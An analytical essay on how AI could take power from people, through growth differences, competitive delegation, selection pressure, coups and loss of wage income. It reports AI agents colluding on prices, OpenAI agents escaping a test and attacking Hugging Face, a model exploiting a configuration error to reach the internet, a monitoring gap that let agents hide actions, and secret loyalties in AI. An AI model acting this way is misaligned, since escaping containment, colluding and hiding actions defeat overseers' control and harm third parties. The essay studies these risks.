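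Christiano's answer addresses the worry about competition, because an instruction to gain flexible influence is broad enough that an AI can follow it without falling behind. But the user is then much less able to check what the AI is doing. In the trading example, a company that approves each trade can see when something is wrong, while one that asks only for "influence we can use later" has to trust the agent's account of what it has gained and how. That company still has power only if it can stop the agent and spend the proceeds, and it may not find out whether it can until it tries.

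### How much a difference in growth matters

How closely do people have to match the AI? If both sides' resources grow at steady rates, the side with the higher rate eventually owns nearly everything, however little it had at the start. Suppose the AI begins with a share s, its resources grow at a rate a each year, and people's grow at a rate h. The two sides are equal after

t = ln((1 − s)/s) / ln((1 + a)/(1 + h))

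years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| AI's starting share | AI growth per year | Human growth per year | Years until they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 20% | about 554 |
| 1% | 30% | 20% | about 57 |
| 1% | 100% | 20% | about 9 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 20% | about 86 |
| 10% | 30% | 20% | about 27 |

The AI doesn't need a better strategy to grow its wealth by 30% a year while people grow theirs by 20%. Both sides could earn 30%, with people spending a third of it on living expenses. At those rates, the AI catches up after 57 years and has 99% of the combined wealth after another 57. Growth of 20% a year for that long would be extraordinary, but the AI would also catch up in 57 years if human wealth grew by 3% a year and its own by 11.6%, because the ratio between the two would change at the same rate.

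Cutting the starting share from 1% to 0.1% delays parity by only 29 years. Preventing thefts by AI systems is still worthwhile, but it can't compensate for a lasting difference in growth.

How long the difference lasts matters much more. If the AI's wealth doubles every year but people learn to match its strategies after two years, its share of wealth rises from 1% to about 2.7% and stops there. If they take five years, it reaches about 11%. People therefore don't have to match every strategy immediately, as long as they do so before the AI's share is large.

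High growth is also hard to sustain. If the agent's $5 million doubled every year for nine years, it would become more than $2.5 billion. A trade that makes money with $5 million may not work with billions, because large orders move prices and attract imitators. The calculation doesn't include this effect, taxes, or any attempt by people to take the money back.

### Grace's argument about people with tools

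Christiano's condition is demanding because it assumes that people need aligned AI agents to keep up. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suggests that they might manage with AI tools, which do difficult mental work on request but don't pursue goals of their own.

Grace argues that an AI agent should be compared with a person who has the latest tools. In 2015, an AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than a human artist. By late 2022, artists had image generators, and the same agent might have been barely faster than them. If people always have tools about as capable as the agents, the agents may never get far ahead. Grace doesn't claim that people would win, but with a smaller gap they would lose control more slowly and could more easily make up the difference, for instance by subsidising human involvement.

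Grace sees three advantages that an agent might keep. Developers might be unable to train some abilities into a system without making it an agent. An agent also has access to the final goal at every step, while a tool has only its part of the job. And using one's own mind is smoother than using a tool. Someone who is quick at mental arithmetic will use it all day, for example to find the cheapest groceries, while other people won't bother to get out a calculator for that. But anyone will get out a calculator before buying a house, so she expects the third advantage to matter most for brief, fast and unimportant tasks.

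Employers may also trust people with tools more than AI agents. An employer who can't determine an agent's goals has a reason to avoid it, even if it is harmless. In some kinds of work, AI also has little room to outperform people. For example, no machine can beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses, and even a brilliant designer can do little to improve the fork.

Contests for power are less reassuring, because success depends on being better than the opponent. The stronger side can always win more, even if the two sides together gain nothing. Grace gives the example of superb AI prosecutors facing equally superb AI defence lawyers, which leaves the outcome unchanged. The outcome would be very different if only one side had AI lawyers.

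A common reply to Grace uses chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For some years afterwards, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters using computers. But chess programs kept improving, and human help stopped being an advantage. A person who overrules a modern program usually picks a worse move.

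Chess shows that tools may keep people competitive only for a while, but not that people lose power afterwards. A player who copied every move from a program would play exactly as well as the program and would still collect the prize money. This works because the program is designed to win the game, which is also what the player wants. A company has no such agreed aim, and an AI agent that makes all its decisions may be pursuing something else. Once human judgement stops helping, people who use AI as a tool therefore need AI that can safely make the decisions, which is Christiano's condition.

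### Experiments with people and AI together

Experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together give some idea of how far other work resembles chess. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, as Grace would expect, but on average they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

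How well people and AI did together depended on which was stronger alone. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they reached 69%. The people knew enough about birds to tell when the AI was wrong, but with the reviews they overruled it too often when it was right.

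People working with AI did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text, than on tasks that involved making a decision. This slightly weakens Grace's argument, since using power consists largely of making decisions.

Later medical trials had mixed results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with only conventional resources. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so leaving the final decision to them caused no measurable loss. But the trial was small, and within its margin of error, doctors using GPT-4 could have done up to 9 points worse than GPT-4 alone, or up to 7 points better.

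Members of the public got much less from similar tools. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who could use whatever they normally would at home. Some users left out important details, and some didn't pick the right answer from the models' suggestions.

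This is a much larger loss than you would expect from Grace's comparison with a calculator, and deciding whether to call an ambulance matters. The contrast with the doctors suggests that a tool keeps people competitive only if they know enough to ask the right question and recognise a good answer. As AI gets better, fewer people in any given field will know enough to do that, which gives companies a reason to stop asking for human approval.

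The evidence has two serious limits. First, the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are far more capable. Better systems might ask users for the missing details, which would help people, or they might surpass the experts, which would make human corrections less useful. Second, the experiments measured performance on single tasks, whereas the growth calculation depends on small differences that persist for years. To test whether people can keep up, researchers would have to compare organisations run by people using AI tools with those run by AI agents, and track how each uses its earnings.

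## How competition moves decisions to AI systems

People who could keep up by using AI as a tool may still let it make their decisions, because a competitor that does so is faster or cheaper. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power and no company wants it to happen.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two trading firms use equally good AI agents. Each firm can have people review every large trade, or it can delegate and let the agent act immediately. If both keep human review, each earns 10. If only one delegates, it reaches the best trades first and earns 14, while the other earns 4. If both delegate, neither is faster and both lose money on mistakes a reviewer would have caught, so each earns 7.

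| What this firm earns | Rival keeps review | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps review | 10 | 4 |
| This firm delegates | 14 | 7 |

Each firm earns more by delegating whatever its rival does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if the rival keeps review, and 7 instead of 4 if the rival also delegates. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms delegate and each earns 3 less than if both had kept review.

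Now suppose that unreviewed trades also hurt people outside the two firms, for instance by setting off a crash, and that a regulator charges each delegating firm 6 for the harm. Delegating now earns 8 if the rival keeps review and 1 if it doesn't. Review still earns 10 and 4, so it is the better choice in both cases. The agents are no worse than before and the firms compete just as hard, so the result has changed only because the firms now pay for the harm.

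A charge above 4 makes review the better choice in both cases, but only if the firm expects to pay it. If victims can trace the harm to the firm only half the time, the firm pays an average of 3 on a charge of 6, and delegating against a careful rival still earns 11. Rare disasters cause a similar problem. A 1% chance of causing 600 in damage also has an expected cost of 6, but a firm with assets of 200 can't pay more than that, so it expects to lose only 2 and delegates anyway. Liability is therefore weakest against the very large accidents that most worry writers on AI risk.

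The game doesn't show that the public loses. If both firms earn 7 because they cut their fees, their customers may have gained more than the firms lost.

Firms that compete repeatedly can also escape the dilemma. Suppose each firm keeps review until the other drops it, then delegates permanently. Dropping review first gains a firm 4 now and costs it 3 in every later round, so keeping review is worthwhile if the firm values next round's earnings at 4/7 (about 57%) or more of this round's. But each firm must be able to see whether the other keeps review, and neither can expect to drive the other out of business first.

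### Four incentives to adopt AI

The payoffs above are assumptions. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe four incentives that could push real firms in the same direction.

*Competitive pressure* gives companies an incentive to hand decisions to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investments and supply chains, so that companies with strict human oversight fall behind and may eventually be unable to compete. Human review also takes up a larger share of a project's time as AI speeds up the rest. Suppose a project takes ten days, two of them for human review. If AI does the other eight days' work ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 days. Dropping review would then cut the project's length by 71%, compared with 20% before. Something similar has happened at Anthropic, where human code review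 became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

*Scalability* favours AI. A human expert takes years to train and can't be copied, but a company with enough computers can run another copy of an AI system immediately. Investors have a reason to prefer businesses that can grow this way. In the game, scalability would help the delegating firm take on all its rival's customers at once.

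*Governance gaps* arise because rules made for human workers don't apply to AI. Employers must meet minimum wage and safety standards for their workers and pay social security contributions. Suppose an employee takes home 70 but costs the company 100 after taxes and contributions. An AI system that does the same work for 90 is cheaper for the company, even though the employee would be cheaper without taxes and contributions. This tax difference is harder to dispute than Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI operates in a "regulatory vacuum", which was too strong even in January 2025, since ordinary liability law applied and the European Union had already passed its AI Act.

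*Anticipatory disinvestment* means that people stop developing skills they expect AI to replace. A student who thinks AI will do most auditing by the time she qualifies will train for something else, and accounting firms that expect the same will hire fewer juniors. Ten years later there may be too few experienced auditors to check the AI's work, even if the AI turned out worse than expected.

This last incentive can therefore apply before AI makes good decisions. The other three apply only when AI decisions are good enough that reviewing them costs more than the mistakes it prevents. A bank that could lose its licence over one bad decision, for example, has reason to keep a slow human reviewer if that reviewer catches errors.

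### Does selection favour selfish AI?

Competition might also affect which AI systems survive. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three. Companies adapt them to different uses, developers build new systems from the designs and data of old ones, and customers adopt whatever works best.

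Hendrycks then argues that the systems that spread will tend to be selfish, meaning that they act in ways that increase their own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so integrated into daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. People are more likely to get rid of the first, so the second tends to last. Similarly, an agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The agent with more options will sometimes earn more, and other companies may copy it.

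Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. His definition often covers an AI system that takes over someone's job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also counts AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. Either kind of system could still give all its earnings to its owner, so selection for this kind of selfishness needn't move any power to AI systems. Selection for being hard to switch off is more worrying, because it makes the mandate harder to revoke.

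The three conditions also don't determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Chrome displaced Internet Explorer largely because it worked better for users, who could still uninstall it.

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make the related objection that AI development resembles domestication more than evolution in the wild. They argue that even in a ruthless market, developers can choose obedient systems to copy, just as breeders chose docile dogs. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that escaped human supervision and reproduced on their own could be very dangerous.

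If 1% of AI systems had a trait that made them hard to remove, and these systems left 5% more successors in each generation than the others did, the trait would reach half the population after about 94 generations. If developers also found and discarded one in ten of the systems with the trait in each generation, the trait would become rarer, because 1.05 × 0.9 is less than 1. Boudry and Friederich's objection depends on developers recognising the trait and wanting to remove it. Hendrycks doubts both, because a system may only appear useful and a developer racing against competitors may tolerate the trait.

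The argument also depends on how long a generation lasts. At two generations a year, 94 generations would take 47 years, leaving plenty of time to notice a problem. Hendrycks expects generations to become much shorter, possibly minutes or less, once AI systems can modify themselves. His argument is therefore much stronger for systems that copy and change themselves than for models that a company trains and releases. He also accepts that unprecedented coordination could stop the process by removing the competition that drives it.

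### When delegation becomes a loss of power

A firm that hands over a decision to an AI system has not necessarily lost power, because it may still be able to take the decision back. In the game, though, a firm that returns to human review while its rival delegates sees its earnings fall from 7 to 4 a round, even if all its old staff are still available. In practice they usually won't be, and the cost of returning to human review tends to rise over time.

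Part of the reason is that other businesses come to depend on the AI system. Suppose a company lets an agent choose its suppliers. After a few years, the suppliers plan production around the agent's forecasts, the warehouses run on its schedules, and the bank uses its reports to set the company's credit limit. If the company then wanted to stop the agent, it would have to renegotiate with all of them.

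Skills can fade much sooner than that. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, doctors at a clinic that switched the AI off would find fewer growths than they did before the clinic adopted it.

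When an automated system acts quickly, the power to revoke its authority is less useful, even if revoking it is easy. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital placed a large number of unintended orders and lost the firm about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. Knight had the right to stop the program at any time, but it didn't work out what was happening soon enough.

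If AI comes to run most of the economy, people may also need AI to tell them when to take back authority they have given to AI systems. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, expects people to understand less of what AI systems do and so to judge them increasingly by results. Other AI systems would detect and correct most bad behaviour, and might even handle law enforcement. Christiano doesn't think this is bad in itself. Even in his optimistic scenarios, AI systems acting together could eventually take over, but they don't want to. People could still give the order to stop, but they would depend on AI systems to carry it out.

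### Competition among AI systems

Competition between firms gives AI systems more work, but each system keeps less of the proceeds when it has to compete with other systems for that work. Suppose a job costs an AI system 4 and a customer would pay up to 10. If ten systems bid against each other, they will push the price down towards 4, plus any agency rent, which is the extra the customer has to pay because it can't observe their effort. If all ten agree to charge 10, the system that gets the job keeps 6.

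Rival AI systems can also watch each other. If five systems each have an independent 30% chance of noticing and reporting a theft by another, there is an 83% chance that at least one will report it. That chance drops to zero if all five have agreed to keep quiet. Both safeguards fail if AI systems coordinate, and researchers have begun to test how readily they do.

In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for two competing sellers over 300 rounds. The agents weren't told to collude and couldn't talk to each other, yet those running on OpenAI's GPT-4 settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. A year later, Agrawal and colleagues found that sellers in simulated auctions colluded more when they could message each other, and that some models colluded more readily than others.

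A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, went further in a simulated contest that Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, described in February 2026. AI agents ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Opus 4.6, which had been told to maximise its bank balance, persuaded all three competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

But more capable models don't always cooperate more. In a 2025 experiment by Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado, each model in a group had 100 points and could keep them or put them into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed 20% of the time. This is compatible with the pricing results, because a selfish player does best to keep its points in a single round, while sellers who meet repeatedly can all gain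 from high prices. A model that is better at working out its interests might therefore cooperate less in a single round and more when setting prices repeatedly.

The agents in the vending contest fixed prices on behalf of the businesses they ran, so in a real market the owners would have received the profits. Such price-fixing takes money from customers without giving AI systems any power. To gain power this way, the agents would have to coordinate against the owners.

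The best evidence that AI agents might coordinate with each other comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents coordinated on a large scale to get around their developer's limits, but apparently not to keep anything for themselves. They also all worked for one developer, and agents from rival companies might find it harder to trust each other.

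### How much companies have delegated

Some of the most detailed public figures on delegation come from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (fully autonomous work). At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises.

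Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. None of the work was at level 5. Claude either led or worked under people's close direction (level 3) in more than 90% of the work, so people still closely directed it in at least 64%. Claude had a smaller role or none in less than 10%.

The figures depend on how Anthropic sorted the tasks. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic drew on internal records such as Slack messages. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* adds that researchers sampled 20% of activity each week in July and that an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Claude was in effect helping to assess its own responsibilities, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*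 notes that no standard method exists for comparing the results with other companies'.

Supervision at this scale is mostly automated. About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and a monitoring system checked every action before it went ahead. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and around 50 of those reached a human. Business Today reports that this system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people look at roughly one in a million or fewer. This is already close to what Christiano described in 2023, with AI systems catching most of the bad behaviour of other AI systems.

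Outside AI laboratories, people appear to hand over less. Anthropic found that in November 2025, conversations on its Claude.ai website in which people worked through a task with Claude (augmentation) were again more common than those in which they handed the task over (automation). Programmers hand over more but stay involved. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026) summarises the company's data on Claude Code, its programming agent. The longest stretches of work without human input nearly doubled in three months. Experienced users gave the agent more freedom than beginners did but also monitored it more actively.

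All of these numbers come from a company that sells AI agents. The main outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of reviewing the company's data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant and remain in control, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

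Scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI but considers that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The scores cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement.

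In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying they worked about twelve times as fast with it. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of an earlier staff survey, citing its sample size and the framing of its questions. But both figures could be roughly right. If half of the work went twelve times as fast and the other half no faster, the company as a whole would move only about 1.8 times as fast. Pressure to delegate would then fall on the slow half, which people still do themselves.

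### Can a competitor step back?

The delegation game does not describe AI companies exactly. In the game, no company ever slows down alone, but OpenAI did so twice in August and September 2026.

The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold after those two weeks. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

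On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. The pause therefore lasted at most eleven days.

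So a leading company can stop some of its most important work without being forced to. But OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop, since its agents had broken into other companies' systems and it has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. This resembles the version of the game in which the delegating firm pays for the harm. The pauses are much weaker evidence of what a company would do if the losses fell mostly on other people or came only years later.

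The pauses were also short, and not all of OpenAI's competitors paused when it did. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed one training run in August or September and another in September or October. A company also loses more progress by pausing as the field speeds up. If its models improve twice as fast as they used to, a two-week pause in training loses as much progress as a four-week pause would have before.

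Anthropic had warned of this in June in *When AI builds itself*, which called for a way to slow or pause frontier development that laboratories in several countries could verify. The company argued that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman also urged a slower pace, but Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang thought companies could manage this on their own. President Trump rejected new rules. Meanwhile, Anthropic's own development was going about twice as fast as before.

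In the repeated game, each firm keeps the agreement only because it can see whether the other does. Competition makes AI companies reluctant to give each other that information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could show others how to go faster.

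Outside evaluators could in principle solve this problem by checking a company's work without passing its secrets to competitors. Anthropic plans to give several organisations access comparable to that of its own staff. An earlier pilot review at OpenAI shows why access matters. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

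## How the people who deploy AI could capture the gains

A company that hands a decision to an AI system can still keep what the decision earns. If the system is aligned with its operator, the operator benefits from its skill. A trading agent's profits go to the company that runs it, and an agent with a better election strategy helps the candidate who uses it. As such systems get better at acquiring power, the people who direct them gain that power.

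Control of a billion capable AI agents could be spread across a billion people or held by one person. Power could end up with a few people by force, if they use AI to take over a state, or through ordinary business, if income that used to go to workers goes to the owners of AI.

### Coups without accomplices

Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to run the country and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people may refuse. In 1973, for example, the US attorney general resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check by letting leaders replace the people who might refuse.

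A coup leader could more easily get every commander to obey if the commanders were copies of one AI system, even if that system were as likely to refuse as each human. Suppose a coup needs twenty human commanders, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all twenty obey is only about 12%. If the commanders are instead twenty copies of an AI system that has a 10% chance of refusing, and the copies all decide alike, the chance that all twenty obey is 90%.

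Copying could also help prevent a coup. If developers could make one system reliably refuse to assist a coup, every copy of it would refuse too. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train AI systems not to assist coups. They also want armies to buy from several independent suppliers.

Leaders who commission AI systems may want those systems to obey them. Davidson and colleagues imagine a head of state who insists that military robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. War seems close, so the army deploys the robots quickly. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but their training doesn't specify which comes first. A better rule would be hard to write because, in a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may disagree about what is legal, and a robot may not know enough about the situation to judge.

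AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The chief executive of an AI company might tell the company's AI researchers to build a next generation that secretly serves him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until governments and armies were using systems loyal to him. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought this would still be very difficult, because it would take a lot of technical work that other employees would notice. It would become easier if AI did the work and those employees had left. Detection methods may also improve, but auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were checking, or no access to its training data.

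A small group that had the best AI to itself might not need an army at first. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough chips for about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion human equivalents. Each could work almost five times as many hours as an American employee, giving the company the labour of 5 million to 50 billion people. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, so the company's labour would equal between a quarter of that workforce and 2,500 times as much. This range is too wide to show whether one company could outdo the rest of the world's researchers.

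Their fictional example combines all these dangers. The head of a government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a secret loyalty into every later system, including the army's. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the project head orders combat robots to surround the White House.

Every step of this scenario requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the last step also requires an army that has given AI control of its weapons. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup. Their argument is stronger as a warning about what to avoid when automating an army than as a forecast that coups will become common.

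### When several checks fail at once

Hadshar is also worried about power becoming concentrated without a coup. She sees three kinds of checks on powerful people today. Formal checks include laws and elections. Material checks exist because many people have some money, have some ability to use force, or do work that others need. Informational checks exist because people can find out what is going on and the truth is often more convincing than a lie.

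These checks depend on one another, so a court can keep its formal authority but lose the support that makes it effective. Suppose a court orders an AI company to open its records. If AI has replaced most of the staff, there may be no employee left to reveal that the company is hiding some records. If the company pays most of the country's taxes, the government may hesitate to enforce the order. And if voters get their news from the company's AI assistant, they may never hear about the case.

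In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future United States that still holds elections. Political parties use biased AI from large technology companies to choose candidates who suit those companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over how much the state will hand out. Most people are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

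She thinks AI would also tighten the link between wealth and power. The 80,000 Hours profile notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. A billionaire who wants a workforce of that size has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to take part and organise them. With AI, the billionaire could rent more computers and run more copies of the AI, which could earn money to pay for still more computers.

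Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that checks and balances took centuries to develop and suit human speeds and abilities, so they may not carry over to AI. But when one check fails, another can repair it. Journalists can expose a rigged election, and a company's rivals can pay for a lawsuit against it. As 80,000 Hours points out, most people who are powerful today would lose if someone else took nearly all the power, so they have a strong reason to resist.

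Hadshar also says that if AI stopped improving now, she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power. Her worry depends on AI becoming able to do most or all human work, since people would then have no labour to withhold.

### Income without wages

Workers also get power from what they earn. According to Davidson and colleagues, about half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, land and company shares.

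Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, identify two ways AI can increase inequality. Innovators may earn a surplus from their inventions, and AI may change the prices of labour and capital. The second effect reaches people who never deal with an AI company. For example, an accountant's salary might fall because software can do her job, while someone who owns land near a power station might get a higher rent because a company wants to build a data centre there.

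In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, or a shock such as a large war, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was probably wrong about the past but right about the future. Until now, labour and capital have complemented each other. If the rich keep buying hammers, there are eventually too few hands to use them, so each extra hammer is worth less and each pair of hands is worth more. If machines can also do the hammering, more capital no longer makes workers scarce.

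Suppose 100 workers each produce one unit a day, and a robot can produce the same. With 100 robots, the workers earn half of all income. With 900 robots they earn 10%, and with 9,900 they earn 1%, even though no worker's pay has fallen. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* makes the same point by noting that non-Italians together earn more than Italians. It also reports that in every standard model of automation and growth, labour's share of income falls towards zero if automation goes far enough.

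Wages might fall as well. Korinek (2021) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* that technology that replaces workers makes the economy larger but lowers wages. Employers have little reason to pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the job equally well. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1.

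To illustrate what this could mean for inequality, we assume that income from capital is divided in the same proportions as wealth. According to the *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest tenth of adults own about 75% of the world's wealth, the middle 40% own 23%, and the poorest half own 2%. We also assume that these groups receive 32%, 54% and 14% of all wages, shares we chose so that total income roughly matches today's distribution.

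| Wages as a share of all income | Poorest half receives | Middle 40% receives | Richest tenth receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, roughly as today | 8% | 38.5% | 53.5% |
| 20% | 4.4% | 29.2% | 66.4% |
| 0% | 2% | 23% | 75% |

Without wages, the poorest half's share of income would fall by three quarters. If the economy also quadrupled in size, their total income would be the same as today. But the 2% is an average, and many of these people own nothing. Someone with no property and no wage would benefit from growth only if others chose, or were required, to share it.

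Shares of wealth would probably change too. Suppose all capital earns 10% a year, and a richer family saves 80% of its income while a poorer one saves 40%. If neither has wages, their wealth grows by 8% and 4% a year, so the ratio of the richer family's wealth to the poorer one's doubles about every 18 years. Today the poorer family can narrow the gap somewhat by finding better jobs, but it could not do that after full automation.

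Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, responds to Trammell and Patel's claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". He separates questions that people in the debate tend to conflate, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax.

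Capital's share of output can overstate what owners gain, because machines wear out. If a robot costs $100,000, earns $30,000 a year and lasts five years, its owner has to set aside $20,000 a year to replace it, which leaves only $10,000 to spend or invest. People may also keep paying for some work because a human does it, such as live music or childcare. If they spent a quarter of their income on such work, wages could not fall much below a quarter of all income.

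Taxes could in principle prevent most of the harm. Korinek and Stiglitz find that, under plausible conditions, governments could compensate the losers through taxes that don't distort the economy. Korinek's example is a tax on rising land prices, which doesn't reduce the amount of land.

But a government has to want to collect the tax and be strong enough to do it. 80,000 Hours points out that governments now have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, contented people work better and pay more tax. That reason would disappear if AI companies provided nearly all public revenue. The form of compensation also matters. A citizen who gets $2,000 a month from the state can live on it, but whoever can stop the payments has power over her. Shares in her own name would be harder to take away.

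### Would competition spread the gains?

AI developers will capture much of the new wealth only if they can charge far more than their services cost to provide. Early work on the market suggested they might be able to. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, thought the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that one or a few companies already dominated parts of the supply chain.

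A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several could. Training an AI model costs a lot, while answering each question costs little, so it looks wasteful for several companies to each train their own.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the number of companies a market can support depends on the cost of training relative to the size of the market. They describe a market in which $1 billion of training and $5 billion of running costs bring in more than $10 billion of revenue. One company could serve that market for $6 billion. Two would spend $7 billion, about 17% more, because each has to train a model. But if they split $10 billion of revenue equally, each would take in $5 billion and spend $3.5 billion. Up to five companies of equal size could break even if competition didn't lower prices. If training cost $5 billion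 instead, the market could support only one. Fewer companies can therefore survive if training costs grow faster than revenue.

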